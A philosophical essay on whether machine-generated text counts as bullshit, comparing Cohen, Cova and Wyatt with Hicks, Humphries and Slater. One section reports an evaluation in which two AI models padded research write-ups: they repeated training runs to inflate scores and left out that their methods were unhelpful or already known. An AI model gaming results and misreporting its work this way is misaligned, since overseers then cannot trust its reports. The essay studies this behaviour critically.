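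Cohen could answer that the commentators replaced Althusser's claims with better ones of their own. The argument would then be about whether their versions are recognisable as his. People often settle such arguments by asking what the author meant, but Cohen wanted to exclude the author's state of mind. He could instead compare the paraphrases with the text alone, though a text obscure enough to be suspect gives a reader little to compare them with.

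Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, follows Frankfurt in another complaint, that "nonsense" is already a good enough word for what Cohen describes. Easwaran would keep "bullshit" for something that depends on the speaker's state of mind, as "lie" does. A defender of Cohen can reply that plain nonsense, unlike bullshit, deceives nobody. No one who hears "quadruplicity drinks procrastination" would suspect a hidden insight or call the sentence bullshit. But Cohen's criterion does not require that a text seem to make sense, and it needs some such requirement to separate bullshit from plain nonsense.

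### Obscurity on purpose

Some authors deliberately make their writing opaque, which philosophers call **obscurantism**. An obscurantist may believe his claims and fear that nobody would take them seriously if he stated them plainly. He is then not indifferent to truth, so Frankfurt's condition does not apply to him. Under Cohen's criterion, his text has the same status as that of an honest but muddled student. Yet saying that someone is bullshitting you normally accuses him of doing something to you, and of these two writers only the obscurantist is doing that.

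Easwaran, like Filip Buekens and Maarten Boudry, distinguishes obscurantism from bullshit. A pretentious speaker uses jargon to make people admire him, whereas an obscurantist uses it to make them accept what he says. Easwaran holds that an obscurantist is not bullshitting as long as he really wants people to believe what he says.

Cohen says that "bullshitter" can mean someone who tends to produce unclarifiable text or someone who aims to, just as "killer" can apply to a weed-killer, which has no intentions, or to a person who means to kill. Those who aim to produce such text rely on its obscurity to impress people or to give a claim support it lacks, while innocent speakers are its victims. Some writers produce it while aiming only to be profound. Cohen quotes a comment by the philosopher Michael Otsuka that academics can see that their lucid sentences are not profound, but can go on believing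 that their unclarifiable ones are, because it is hard to show otherwise.

According to Lewis, Cohen in 2000 described the bullshitter entirely by how he behaves in argument. When a bullshitter meets a good objection, he moves to another obscure position without working out how much of the old one the objection has damaged, whereas a dogmatist keeps his position whatever the criticism.

Cohen's criterion does not cover the obscurantist who has something to say, however little. Easwaran quotes Cohen's description of a reader who struggles for ages with a forbidding text, finally finds some sense in it, and reports this with enthusiasm. What the reader has found is a banality that the author could have expressed in a couple of sentences. If the reader is right about what the text says, then the text can be made clear, so it is not bullshit by this criterion, even if the author worked hard to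 hide a commonplace.

### Sentences assembled at random

Cohen's criterion does not mention a speaker, so it applies directly to machine-generated text. For *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) showed people sentences made by randomly assembling buzzwords in a grammatical order, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Participants rated how profound each sentence was from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound).

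Many people found some meaning in them. *It's still bullshit* (2016), a later article by the same researchers, lists the highest-rated sentences from their second study. "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth" and a sentence containing "as you self-actualize, you will enter into infinite empathy that transcends understanding" each scored an average of 2.87, slightly below the middle of the scale. Both had standard deviations above 1.1, so ratings varied widely. *The pseudo, the profound and the pseudo-profound* (2015), from the University of Bath, reports the researchers' conclusion that a bias toward accepting statements as true may help explain why people are taken in.

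These two sentences differ by Cohen's criterion. Nobody can say what would be different if perceptual reality did *not* transcend subtle truth. The sentence about empathy, however, seems to claim that people who fulfil their potential come to feel for others more deeply than they can explain. That claim is vague and perhaps false, but it is recognisably a version of the original and clear enough to deny. A random process, like a careless speaker, can therefore produce a sentence that is not bullshit by Cohen's criterion.

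In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, the physician Dalton (2016) objected that the researchers had decided in advance that the sentences were bullshit because a computer had generated them, without asking what effect they had on the participants. Some participants may have gained a glimpse of insight or wisdom. Dalton added, as quoted in Improbable Research's *Recent progress in bullshit studies* (2016), that apparent nonsense and paradox are central to many wisdom traditions, and gave the Zen kōan as an example.

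Pennycook and colleagues agreed that some readers might find the sentences profound, but replied that whether a text is bullshit depends on how it was produced, not on what readers find in it. These sentences were constructed without concern for the truth, which they considered enough to meet Frankfurt's definition. On this view, the sentence about empathy is also bullshit, as is any sensible sentence the programs happen to produce.

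Cohen cannot give that answer, because he holds that the process does not matter, so he has to ask whether the sentences are suggestive. If one reader's moment of insight were enough, hardly any text would be bullshit, since people can have a good idea while staring at almost anything. A stricter test would again be to change the words. If "Stillness shapes boundless potential" would have set the reader thinking just as well as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", the insight depended little on the particular sentence. Dalton may be right that the participants gained something, but that would not show that the sentence had the value Cohen finds in a good poem.

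### A reference that does not exist

Language models seldom write like these programs. Wyatt describes a more typical failure, in which ChatGPT listed recent articles on theories of truth that nobody had written. Suppose a model tells a student that a philosopher named Ellen Marsh published an article called "Truth without Facts" in a particular journal in 2019, but no such article exists. The table compares this claim with one of the random sentences.

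| | "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" | The claim about Marsh's article |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader put it clearly in other words? | No | Yes |
| What would be different if its negation were true? | Nothing that anyone can name | The journal's 2019 issues would not contain the article |
| How could a reader check it? | There is nothing definite to check | By reading the journal's list of contents |
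| Is it bullshit by Cohen's criterion? | Yes, unless it is suggestive | No |

The table does not depend on whether either program had beliefs, intentions or concerns. It does assume that words produced by a machine have their ordinary English meanings, which some philosophers dispute. Given that assumption, the claim about Marsh does not meet the criterion, because it is clear. The student knows exactly what to look for in the library, which is how she discovers that the claim is false. ChatGPT's story about John Major does not meet the criterion either, since anyone can understand what is supposed to have happened in the summer of 1992.

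Cohen's other two defects do not obviously cover the invented reference. It is not irretrievably speculative, because a reader could check the journal in a few minutes. Nor is it a grossly bad argument, because on its own it is not an argument. Cohen could call it grossly insensitive to the evidence, but if one false statement is enough for that, every wrong telephone number is bullshit too. The charge of rubbish is more plausible if the model's output goes on to include the claim that truth does not depend on facts, with Marsh's article as its only support. The argument would then be bullshit, but a reader who accepted the reference could not tell this from the text alone.

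## Cova and Wyatt: text that promises more than it delivers

The student who went looking for Ellen Marsh's article understood the reference, which seemed to offer her something to read, but the article did not exist. For Cova, a claim is bullshit when it seems to offer more than it contains. Text that nobody can make clear, Cohen's main concern, is then one case among several.

### From the menu to a definition

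Cova starts from the menu that dresses up fish and potatoes and the CV that dresses up two months of typing. He adds a cartoon by the French artist Gotlib, in which a diner orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and looks disappointed when the waiter brings sardines in oil. Cova calls such cases "truth-tracking bullshit", since a diner used to such menus could guess roughly what the kitchen would send out. But the words stop being impressive as soon as anyone asks what they mean. On his account, a claim is bullshit when:

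1. someone presents it as an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or it looks like one at first sight;
2. a minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find its contribution much less interesting.

A contribution is *interesting* if it gives a surprising or illuminating answer to a question that matters to us. It may bring new information or help us fit together what we already knew. Cova admits he relies on an intuitive understanding of the word, because he thinks whether something is interesting depends on how people respond to it.

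A *minimally competent* inquirer understands the words in the claim, has a basic grasp of any theory they belong to, can spot obvious fallacies and knows what most people around her know. She need not be a specialist, though a technical claim requires some training. Cova illustrates this with two sentences from a psychological test. One says that the total entropy of interacting systems increases in a natural thermodynamic process, which is sound physics. The other says that, without surface tension or refraction, the "capacity" of an atomic structure disperses throughout the object. Cova could not tell which was bullshit, but he expects most people who know basic physics could.

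*Closer inspection* has two steps. The inquirer asks what the claim means, then looks up easily accessible information to see whether it is trivial and whether it is true, or at least based on reasonable evidence. Cova limits the inquirer to easy checks so that honest errors do not count as bullshit. If a colleague needs years of work to disprove a scientist's bold but plausible hypothesis, the hypothesis has contributed less than it seemed to, but an easy check would not have shown this.

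Claims can fail the inspection in several ways, of which Cova lists five:

- *The claim is meaningless.* The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan ended a 1973 television interview with two baffling sentences, and reportedly told a colleague later that he had said them for the assonances.
- *It is obviously false*, like the claim that homeopathy can cure cancer.
- *It is true but trivial*, like the news that the fisherman's hodgepodge contains fish.
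- *Nobody could ground it in evidence*, as with a guess at Cleopatra's last thoughts.
- *It is irrelevant*, like the remarks about the Supreme Court that Carson's politician offers in place of an answer.

The account handles some cases that troubled its rivals. John took equal care over both television documentaries, but only the claim that homeopathy cures cancer fails when somebody checks it. The account also classifies some lies, but not all, as bullshit. A cheating husband who says he had lunch with Bob from accounting is merely lying, whereas one who says he had lunch with Barack Obama is also bullshitting, because he promises something much more interesting. The account also helps explain why conscientious people produce bullshit. In Cova's view, professors write wildly flattering reference letters because a plain letter would lose out to more flattering ones, not because professors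 have stopped caring about truth.

Another of Cova's verdicts fits his definition less well. He calls it "definitely bullshit" when someone tells a badly injured person that help is on its way, with no idea whether it is. But suppose an ambulance happens to be two streets away. The claim is then true, a phone call would confirm it, and hardly anything could matter more to the injured person. By Cova's definition, it should not count as bullshit. It seems to be bullshit only because the speaker was guessing, which is a fact about how he came to say it.

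Cova also claims support from the psychologists who tested random sentences, because their 2015 definition of bullshit mentions only the text: something that implies but does not contain adequate meaning or truth. But in their reply to Dalton, *It's still bullshit*, they appealed instead to how the text was produced, so it is doubtful that they support his view.

### Why Cova's bullshitter still needs a mind

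Cova thinks people can bullshit an audience without uttering any bullshit, so he rejects the simple definition of bullshitting as producing bullshit on purpose. For example, a pseudo-expert memorises a few facts that anyone with some training in a field would know, and recites them to outsiders to pass for an authority. The facts are correct and new to his listeners. Likewise, a public figure who condemns wrongdoers only to improve his image may say nothing implausible about morality. Perfume advertisements often show beautiful, puzzling images and make no claims, yet viewers feel that someone is bullshitting them.

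In each case the communicator cares more about leaving a general impression than about getting the audience to accept any particular claim. The same is true of a well-qualified applicant who writes an honest CV, so Cova also requires the bullshitter to know that he has no good reason to think that what he communicates justifies the impression. The pseudo-expert knows that his handful of facts does not make him an expert. A sincere homeopath lacks this knowledge, so she can produce bullshit without bullshitting.

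### The case for judging machines by their output

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of whatever it writes, and therefore always produces at least soft bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan replied in 2025, in an article that Wyatt summarises. They agree that language models produce bullshit but reject indifference as the explanation. Developers fine-tune many models for correctness, and those models appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Gunkel and Coghlan argue that flaws in the text better explain why it is bullshit, and they name "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity". Their approach also avoids assuming that a model can care about truth.

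They also argue that a good account should be selective, counting some machine output as bullshit and some not. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five articles that do not exist. In the other, he asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to judge a draft of his paper like a hard-headed referee for the philosophy journal *Mind*. Claude identifies serious flaws in his arguments that he had missed, and he improves the paper. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both outputs bullshit.

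They could accept that, because in Frankfurt's comparison the referee report is a very good counterfeit. The demand for selectivity therefore assumes part of what is in dispute, namely that the quality of the product is what matters. The demand is still reasonable, because calling every output bullshit doesn't tell a user which of the two to rely on.

A process-based account can be selective too, if it considers how a model produced each answer. Training for correctness may leave a model reliable about capital cities but guessing about recent philosophy articles, and a philosopher could count only the guesses as bullshit. Wyatt concedes that a more sophisticated process-based account might answer both arguments. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, complains that the published replies to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, including this one, do not fully meet their argument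 on its own terms. The complaint fits the argument from selectivity, which is a case for a different kind of definition, but it is less fair to the argument about truth-tracking, which is an objection to a premise that Hicks, Humphries and Slater need.

### Wyatt's shorter definition

Gunkel and Coghlan did not work out a detailed account. Wyatt set out to supply one in a conference talk in July 2026 by simplifying Cova's. He keeps the idea that bullshit is hot air but removes interest, competence and inspection from the definition. On his account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. The invented reading list is bullshit because Wyatt wanted to identify real articles and the list contained none. He also wanted to know how to improve his paper, and the referee report is not bullshit because he learned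 that from it.

Wyatt's list of "bullshit-making features" is longer than Cova's list of failures and includes vagueness, ambiguity, inaccuracy, fabrication and being misleading. None of these is part of the definition, but each makes it more likely that an assertion furthers none of the aims. This makes the proposal attractive, because it explains why the same flaw can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. "Come round at about eight" is vague but tells a dinner guest all they need to know, whereas "The train leaves at about eight" may make a traveller miss the train.

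The word "any" is a problem, however. Wyatt retells Gotlib's joke with a New Zealander called Shane, who speaks little French and points at random to a dish on a menu in Nice. The waiter explains in English that it is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence, and Shane orders it and gets sardines. According to Wyatt, the waiter's answer furthers none of Shane's aims, which are to find out what to order, what would be appetising and what he can afford. But it does tell him that the dish comes from the sea, which would be enough for him to avoid it if he hated fish.

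The original menu is even further from meeting Wyatt's definition, since a customer who reads it learns that she will get fish on something mashed. An employer who reads the inflated CV learns that the applicant has worked with data. Both texts further some aim a little, so neither is bullshit for Wyatt, although Cova built his account from these cases. Wyatt could require that an assertion help more than it hinders. He could also compare what it delivers with what it promised, but that would restore much of what he removed.

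### Wrong numbers

Suppose a woman asks her neighbour for a plumber's number, and he accidentally swaps two digits when copying it from his address book. The number does not help her reach the plumber, so by Wyatt's definition it is bullshit, as is every other honest mistake that does not help an inquirer. This is the most serious objection to the definition, because ordinary speakers distinguish sharply between getting something wrong and talking bullshit.

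Saying that inaccuracy merely raises the probability of bullshit does not solve the problem, because a wrong answer still counts as bullshit unless it has some other use, as when the number reaches the plumber's old office and a recording gives the new one. Wyatt has a better reply in his separate definition of bullshitting, under which the neighbour was not bullshitting, since copying down a number usually works. But the number itself is still bullshit on his account, and it is strange to describe two swapped digits as "rubbish or nonsense", the dictionary sense to which Wyatt appeals.

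Cova's restriction to easy checks keeps the disproved hypothesis from counting as bullshit, but not the telephone number, since anyone can discover the mistake by dialling. The number answers a question that matters a great deal to someone standing in water, and it gives her new information, so it is hard to dismiss as too ordinary to be interesting, which is what Cova says about lunch with Bob. If he raises the standard of interest enough to exclude the number, he may also exclude the invented reading list, because five ordinary articles on a familiar topic don't look very interesting either.

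The obvious difference is that the neighbour miscopied a real number, whereas ChatGPT made the titles up. Wyatt counts "completely fabricated" as a feature of the output. Readers can sometimes recognise fabrication from the text alone, since nobody produces five detailed references to nonexistent articles through a copying error. But when only one item is wrong, they often cannot tell invention from error without knowing where the item came from. A definition that uses fabrication to separate bullshit from honest mistakes therefore has to take some account of how the text was produced.

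### What it takes to offer something

Wyatt's definition applies only to an assertion "offered as a contribution". People who offer something normally intend someone to accept it, and Whitcomb took the similar phrase in Stokke and Fallis's definition to involve trying. If offering requires an intention, Wyatt has reintroduced the kind of mental state he wanted to avoid.

Cova's wording suggests a solution, because he requires only that a claim *appear* to contribute. A text could likewise count as offered if it comes where a reader expects the answer to a question. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's responses read as answers to a user's questions, and that anyone who criticises them as false is treating them as claims that could be true. On this reading, the invented list was offered because it came in reply to a request for articles. The same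 titles would not count as offered in a file of dummy data for testing library software, even if the same model had generated them.

The remaining difficulty is the word "assertion". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meanings only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If "meaningless" on Cova's list has their sense, it applies to every machine-written sentence, and his account is no longer selective. But Cova calls a statement meaningless when competent speakers cannot conceive of a situation that would make it true, and any reader can imagine a journal that contains the five articles. Wyatt could also drop the word "assertion" without changing his account much, since he found the flaws in his paper by reading the sentences in Claude's report, whether or not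 they were assertions.

### Bullshitting as a process that mostly yields bullshit

Anyone who applies Cova's definition of bullshitting to a model must say that the model communicates, has concerns and is aware of things. Wyatt considers all of this too contentious and proposes instead that an entity is bullshitting at a given time if and only if it is then carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. His examples of such processes are speculating about things one knows little or nothing about, drafting an insincere diversity statement for a job application and writing the script for a car commercial.

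The honest-mistake objection is more damaging here. A doctor who specialises in very rare diseases may be wrong in most of her first diagnoses, even though nobody could do better. If a wrong diagnosis furthers no aim of the inquiry, most of her first diagnoses are bullshit. Wyatt's definition would then count her as bullshitting whenever she makes one, even when she is right.

Wyatt says that his definition, like Cova's, allows for bullshitting without bullshit. It does, but only when a process that usually produces bullshit happens to produce something better. But Cova's pseudo-expert recites correct facts to people who do not know them, which hardly ever produces bullshit in Wyatt's sense, so Wyatt's definition does not count him as a bullshitter. It also does not count a swindler who mixes one empty claim with nine useful ones.

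On Wyatt's account, whether a language model is bullshitting depends on how we describe the process it is using. "Answering users' questions" may rarely produce bullshit, while "listing recent articles on a specialised topic without searching" may have produced it most of the time in some models. ChatGPT was doing both when it wrote the reading list, and Wyatt does not say which description to use. The narrower one is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a list. But if the description is as narrow as "writing this list", the process has only one result, so anyone or anything that produces bullshit counts as bullshitting.

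Wyatt also asks whether models are *bullshitters*, drawing on Wreen's *A P.S. on B.S.* (2013). Wreen compares bullshitters with smokers. In the weakest sense, a smoker is someone who smokes on a given occasion; in a stronger sense, it is someone disposed to smoke. He adds a parallel pair of senses for people who produce bullshit deliberately. Wyatt sets those aside and makes the other two relative to a context. A model is an "instance bullshitter" in a context if it produces some bullshit there, and a "dispositional bullshitter" if it is disposed to do so.

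To illustrate the second, Wyatt imagines a model trained only on medical articles published between 2000 and 2025, and trained to answer every question directly. Someone asks it when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. The model has no information about Hemings, so in this context it is disposed to produce bullshit. Another model, trained extensively on early American history and trained to answer only when it has the information, is disposed to reply accurately. Wyatt concludes that models are bullshitters "in only a rather weak sense". The sense is weak because nearly everybody is disposed to produce some bullshit in some context. We therefore learn little from calling a model a bullshitter in this sense unless we know the context.

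### Whose aims, and whose competence?

Suppose a student asks for a reading list only to pad a bibliography that her lecturer will never check, so invented titles serve her as well as real ones. If the aims of an inquiry are whatever the user wants, the list is not bullshit. Wyatt describes each of Shane's aims as something to determine, which suggests that only aims of finding something out should count. On that reading, the student has no inquiry for the list to further. But her lecturer may have one, so the same titles could be bullshit in the bibliography.

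Wyatt's definition also makes whether a text is bullshit depend on its actual effect on an inquiry. If a randomly generated sentence advanced somebody's inquiry, as Dalton thought possible, it would not be bullshit relative to that inquiry. Cova can disregard a reader who gets lucky this way, because he asks what a minimally competent inquirer would find.

Cova then has to say which community sets the competent person's standard. He accepts that calling the Earth the centre of the solar system is bullshit in twenty-first-century Europe but was not in the fifteenth century, when a competent person would have found nothing wrong with it. Moberger took such changes as evidence for a process-based account, and Cova replies that they show only that the social context of a claim matters. But a small community of homeopaths is also a social context, and if "what most people know" means what most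 of them know, the claim that homeopathy cures cancer may survive inspection there. Cova presumably means the wider society, though he gives no rule for choosing it.

What counts as "easily accessible information" also changes with technology. Discovering that an article does not exist takes a few seconds with a search engine, but in 1985 it might have taken a day in a distant library. On Cova's account, an invented reference could therefore have failed to count as bullshit in 1985 merely because it was hard to check. This dependence on technology is tolerable for sincere beliefs about the solar system but odd for something made up.

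### Research reports that left things out

A test by the research group Epoch AI provides a real case of inflation by machines. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a technique for post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. Epoch compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

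The models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing, and Sol didn't mention it at all. Both described their mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

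These reports closely resemble the inflated CV, and Cova's definition seems at first to fit them exactly, since they appear to present a new technique that works but contain much less. Someone familiar with the field could recognise that the ideas were old, but she would need the experimental records to discover that repeated runs had inflated the scores. Epoch's researchers had to check every result. If such checking goes beyond easily accessible information, the restriction that keeps a bold hypothesis from counting as bullshit also excludes a well-hidden exaggeration.

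Wyatt's definition is hard to apply to the same reports because it covers assertions, and much of the fault lay in what the models omitted. A description of a mechanism can be accurate, and a reported score can come from a real training run. If we instead judge each write-up as a whole, Sol's is not bullshit, because it slightly furthered the search for a better technique. Fable 5's is harder to defend because its method improved nothing.

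Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently. Both models noted in their transcripts that the extra runs would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which is evidence against simple confusion. Whether the models were bullshitting in Cova's sense depends on whether such passages show awareness. Epoch's researchers did not have to answer that question to establish that the reports were inflated, because they could compare the reports with the training runs.

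## Whether something without attitudes can be indifferent, or say anything

Epoch's researchers could show that the models' reports were inflated without deciding whether a model is aware of anything. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that Frankfurt's analysis also applies to ChatGPT whether or not it is aware of anything. They reason that if a machine cares about nothing, it doesn't care about truth.

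### The argument for soft bullshit

They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Only the hard kind also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. Their argument about ChatGPT has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An utterance is bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. A speaker is indifferent to this if he has no concern either to convey the truth or to hide it.
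3. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
4. If it has none, it has no concern to convey the truth or to hide it.
5. If it has some, they are to produce convincing, human-like text, because its developers designed it for that and not for accuracy.
6. Therefore, whatever ChatGPT utters is bullshit.

The bullshit is at least soft, because something with no intentions does not intend to mislead anyone. They support the second premise by pointing out that Frankfurt often describes bullshit by what is missing, as when he writes of a "lack of concern with truth".

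Gunkel and Coghlan point out that developers train many models for correctness, which is an objection to the fifth premise but not the fourth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, training for accuracy has not given it a concern for truth, and its accurate answers are bullshit too. Hicks and his co-authors accept this, writing in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it says true things.

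### Not caring and being unable to care

Gunkel and Coghlan's second objection concerns the word "indifferent". As Wyatt reports it, a human soft bullshitter does not care whether certain claims are true but is capable of caring, whereas it is highly contentious whether a language model can care.

Indifference does not seem to require a positive attitude of not caring, even in people, though Fisher notes that one could add this stronger requirement. Edwina, who writes the advertisement for the weight-loss pill, has never wondered whether the pill is safe, so she has no attitude to the question, but she is clearly indifferent to it. Unlike a teapot, she is able to care. Similarly, a stone cannot see but isn't blind, because stones are not the kind of thing that sees.

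If indifference requires this capacity, the argument fails, because ChatGPT's lack of intentions doesn't make it indifferent. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that by "indifferent" they mean only an absence of concern. They may use the word that way, but then a rock is indifferent too. They raise this case themselves and agree that it would be absurd to call rocks bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text, appears to perform speech acts and has a design that makes its text convincing. On this view a rock is as indifferent as ChatGPT, and the only reason it doesn't count as a bullshitter is that it never utters anything.

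Other machines do produce sentences. Suppose a railway's software tracks a train by satellite, checks its position against the signals and announces that the 9.15 to Leeds is running twelve minutes late. The software has no concerns, including any concern for the truth, so if producing a sentence is enough for uttering it, the announcement is bullshit, however accurate it is. The same holds for a mindless language model whose operators make it check every sentence against reliable sources before a user sees it, because the checks make its answers more likely to be true but cannot give it a concern for the truth.

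Hicks, Humphries and Slater could exclude the announcement because engineers designed the railway's software to be accurate, whereas ChatGPT's developers designed it to be convincing. This distinction is sensible, but it would also exclude a mindless model designed for accuracy, so a machine's lack of concern for truth would no longer be what makes its output bullshit. Routledge also finds that the Frankfurtian critique of ChatGPT has implausible implications, and turns to philosophical theories of function to understand what models do.

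### Wind, pebbles and microphones

Fisher is willing to grant that something without attitudes can be indifferent to truth, but she thinks this leaves the problem of whether it can say anything. When wind in the trees makes a sound like "shhh", nobody has asked for quiet, and when stones on a beach happen to form the word "hi", nobody has said hello. On the standard view, a speaker needs intentions, which the wind and the stones lack. If ChatGPT lacks them too, it is not a speaker, and it says nothing whose truth it could be indifferent to. Assuming that ChatGPT has no attitudes therefore makes it easy to show that it is indifferent but hard to treat it as a speaker, and the definition of bullshit requires both.

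In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne explain why assertion might require attitudes. Someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to practise her pronunciation or test a microphone understands the sentence but is not asserting it. Assertion does not require belief, since liars assert things they do not believe. But a liar can believe or disbelieve what he says, and Williams and Bayne find it plausible that assertion requires this ability. It arguably also requires the ability to form certain intentions. Both objections to the argument about ChatGPT thus rest on capacities. A liar need not believe his claim, and Edwina need not have an attitude to the pill's safety, but both are capable of doing so.

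One reply is that sentences have meaning by convention, whatever their producer intends. Fisher emphasises that ChatGPT's output differs from the pebbles in this respect. When she asks for the capital of France, ChatGPT produces "The capital of France is Paris" where an answer is expected, because developers trained it on human writing and designed it to respond to questions. The sentence conveys that Paris is the capital even if ChatGPT doesn't intend to convey anything.

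This shows at most that the text is meaningful, not that there is a speaker. A slip of paper in a fortune cookie may contain a prediction of a long journey, but the machine that put it there has not told anyone about a journey. Convention is therefore more useful for judging the text than for calling ChatGPT a bullshitter. Fisher recognises this and defines mindless bullshitting in terms of issuing content rather than saying something.

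### Pretending that a chatbot asserts

The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that people who use chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz 2025) explains this view, called **fictionalism** about chatbots, with a distinction Mallory takes from Kendall Walton. A child who pretends that a sofa is a fire engine is interested in the imaginary fire engine, and a bathtub would serve just as well. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there uses a story about a hunter to direct attention to real stars. Neither friend has to believe in the hunter or even think about him.

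Fictionalists compare talking to a chatbot with using Orion to find a star. The user treats the output as if an informant with beliefs and intentions had asserted it, which helps her learn about the world. She need not be consciously pretending, as long as she would recognise the fiction if challenged.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are sympathetic to this idea, allowing in Scientific American that treating ChatGPT as a partner in conversation may be "a bit of a pretense". But the pretence does not obviously help their argument. The speaker it supplies is an imaginary person with beliefs and intentions, and a user who wants to learn something will normally imagine someone who is trying to inform her. The machine's lack of concerns does not make this imagined informant indifferent, just as the sofa's lack of wheels does not mean that the child's imagined fire engine has none.

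A defender could answer that the real object often settles what is true in the game. If the sofa collapses, the fire engine has crashed. In the same way, if a chatbot keeps inventing articles, its user may reasonably start to imagine a careless informant. But her reason for changing the story is the chatbot's record of inventing things. A reliable chatbot would give her no such reason, even though it cares about truth just as little.

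### Text that only seems to have meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject even the claim that a model's sentences have meaning, because they think that meaning requires intentions that models lack.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous words to argue that meaning depends on intentions. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false, although her words would be true if "bat" meant the equipment. Her intention therefore seems to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages and a speaker has to be using one of them. The necessary attitudes need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the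 animal explains why she used the word.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whose argument Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, think that belonging to a community of speakers can be enough to make a speaker's words refer. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She refers to Peano even though she knows nothing true about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model gets its words from people in a similar way.

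Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke made the same point about someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When the owner calls the aardvark "Napoleon", he is not referring to the emperor.

Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack such intentions is weak. They write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the first step of processing, but later steps change the vector to reflect the surrounding words. Fisher describes a model using context this way to identify "barks" as a verb in a sentence about a dog. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that a difference between two lists of numbers does not make one of them about animals. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar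 of English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing could end up with the same settings as a model trained on ours.

A photocopier in that community would also produce the same marks as one in ours, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. So the thought experiment alone cannot show that a model's output has no meaning. Their better argument is that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* preserves what Carson meant, whereas a model composes sentences that nobody has meant before.

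According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a language model's sentences seem meaningful because readers give them "ersatz meaning" by treating them as the words of a competent speaker. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model replies that a bat can, she naturally takes "bat" to mean the animal, since the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. She may learn something from the reply.

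If machine-written text is meaningless, fictionalism explains how people can still benefit from it, but output-based accounts of bullshit are in difficulty. Cova's account would no longer pick out only some of that text as bullshit, and by Cohen's criterion "The capital of France is Paris" would be as much nonsense as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" whenever a model wrote it. The sentence about Paris would be meaningful in a journalist's article but not in a chatbot's reply, so a reader would have to know where a text came from before judging it, which output-based accounts were supposed to make unnecessary.

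Defenders of the criteria can apply them to ersatz meaning instead. An ordinary reader can give the sentence about Paris a clear interpretation but not the one about wholeness, so the criteria can still distinguish them. But the defenders should not adopt the rule of interpretation that Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend, which is to choose whichever reading is likely to teach us most. Suppose a model writes "Leadership is about being there". This could mean that leaders should turn up, which is true but trivial, or that turning up is all there is to leadership, which is striking but false. A critic who follows the rule will choose the true reading and miss the striking claim that made the sentence seem profound. To detect this kind of bullshit, a critic has to consider both readings.

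### Chatbot apologies

The sentences disputed so far could all be true or false, but chatbots also produce apologies. In October 2024 a user began a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by writing that one of its answers had cost him $130 a few days before. Without asking whether it had given such an answer, Copilot replied that it was really sorry and that his trust was important to it.

Magnus and colleagues consider such apologies bullshit in an informal sense but think that neither Frankfurt's analysis nor Cohen's explains why. An apology can be sincere or insincere but not true or false, so it makes no sense to complain that someone is indifferent to its truth. Cohen's criterion does not help because nothing is wrong with the words themselves, which a person could use to apologise sincerely.

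This is right about the words "I'm sorry" but not about everything said around them. When a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, it replied that this was "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologised for perpetuating a stereotype. Attributing the choice to bias is a claim about what caused the story, and Frankfurt's analysis can apply to it as it can to any other claim. Copilot's statement that the user's trust was important to it is also either true or false.

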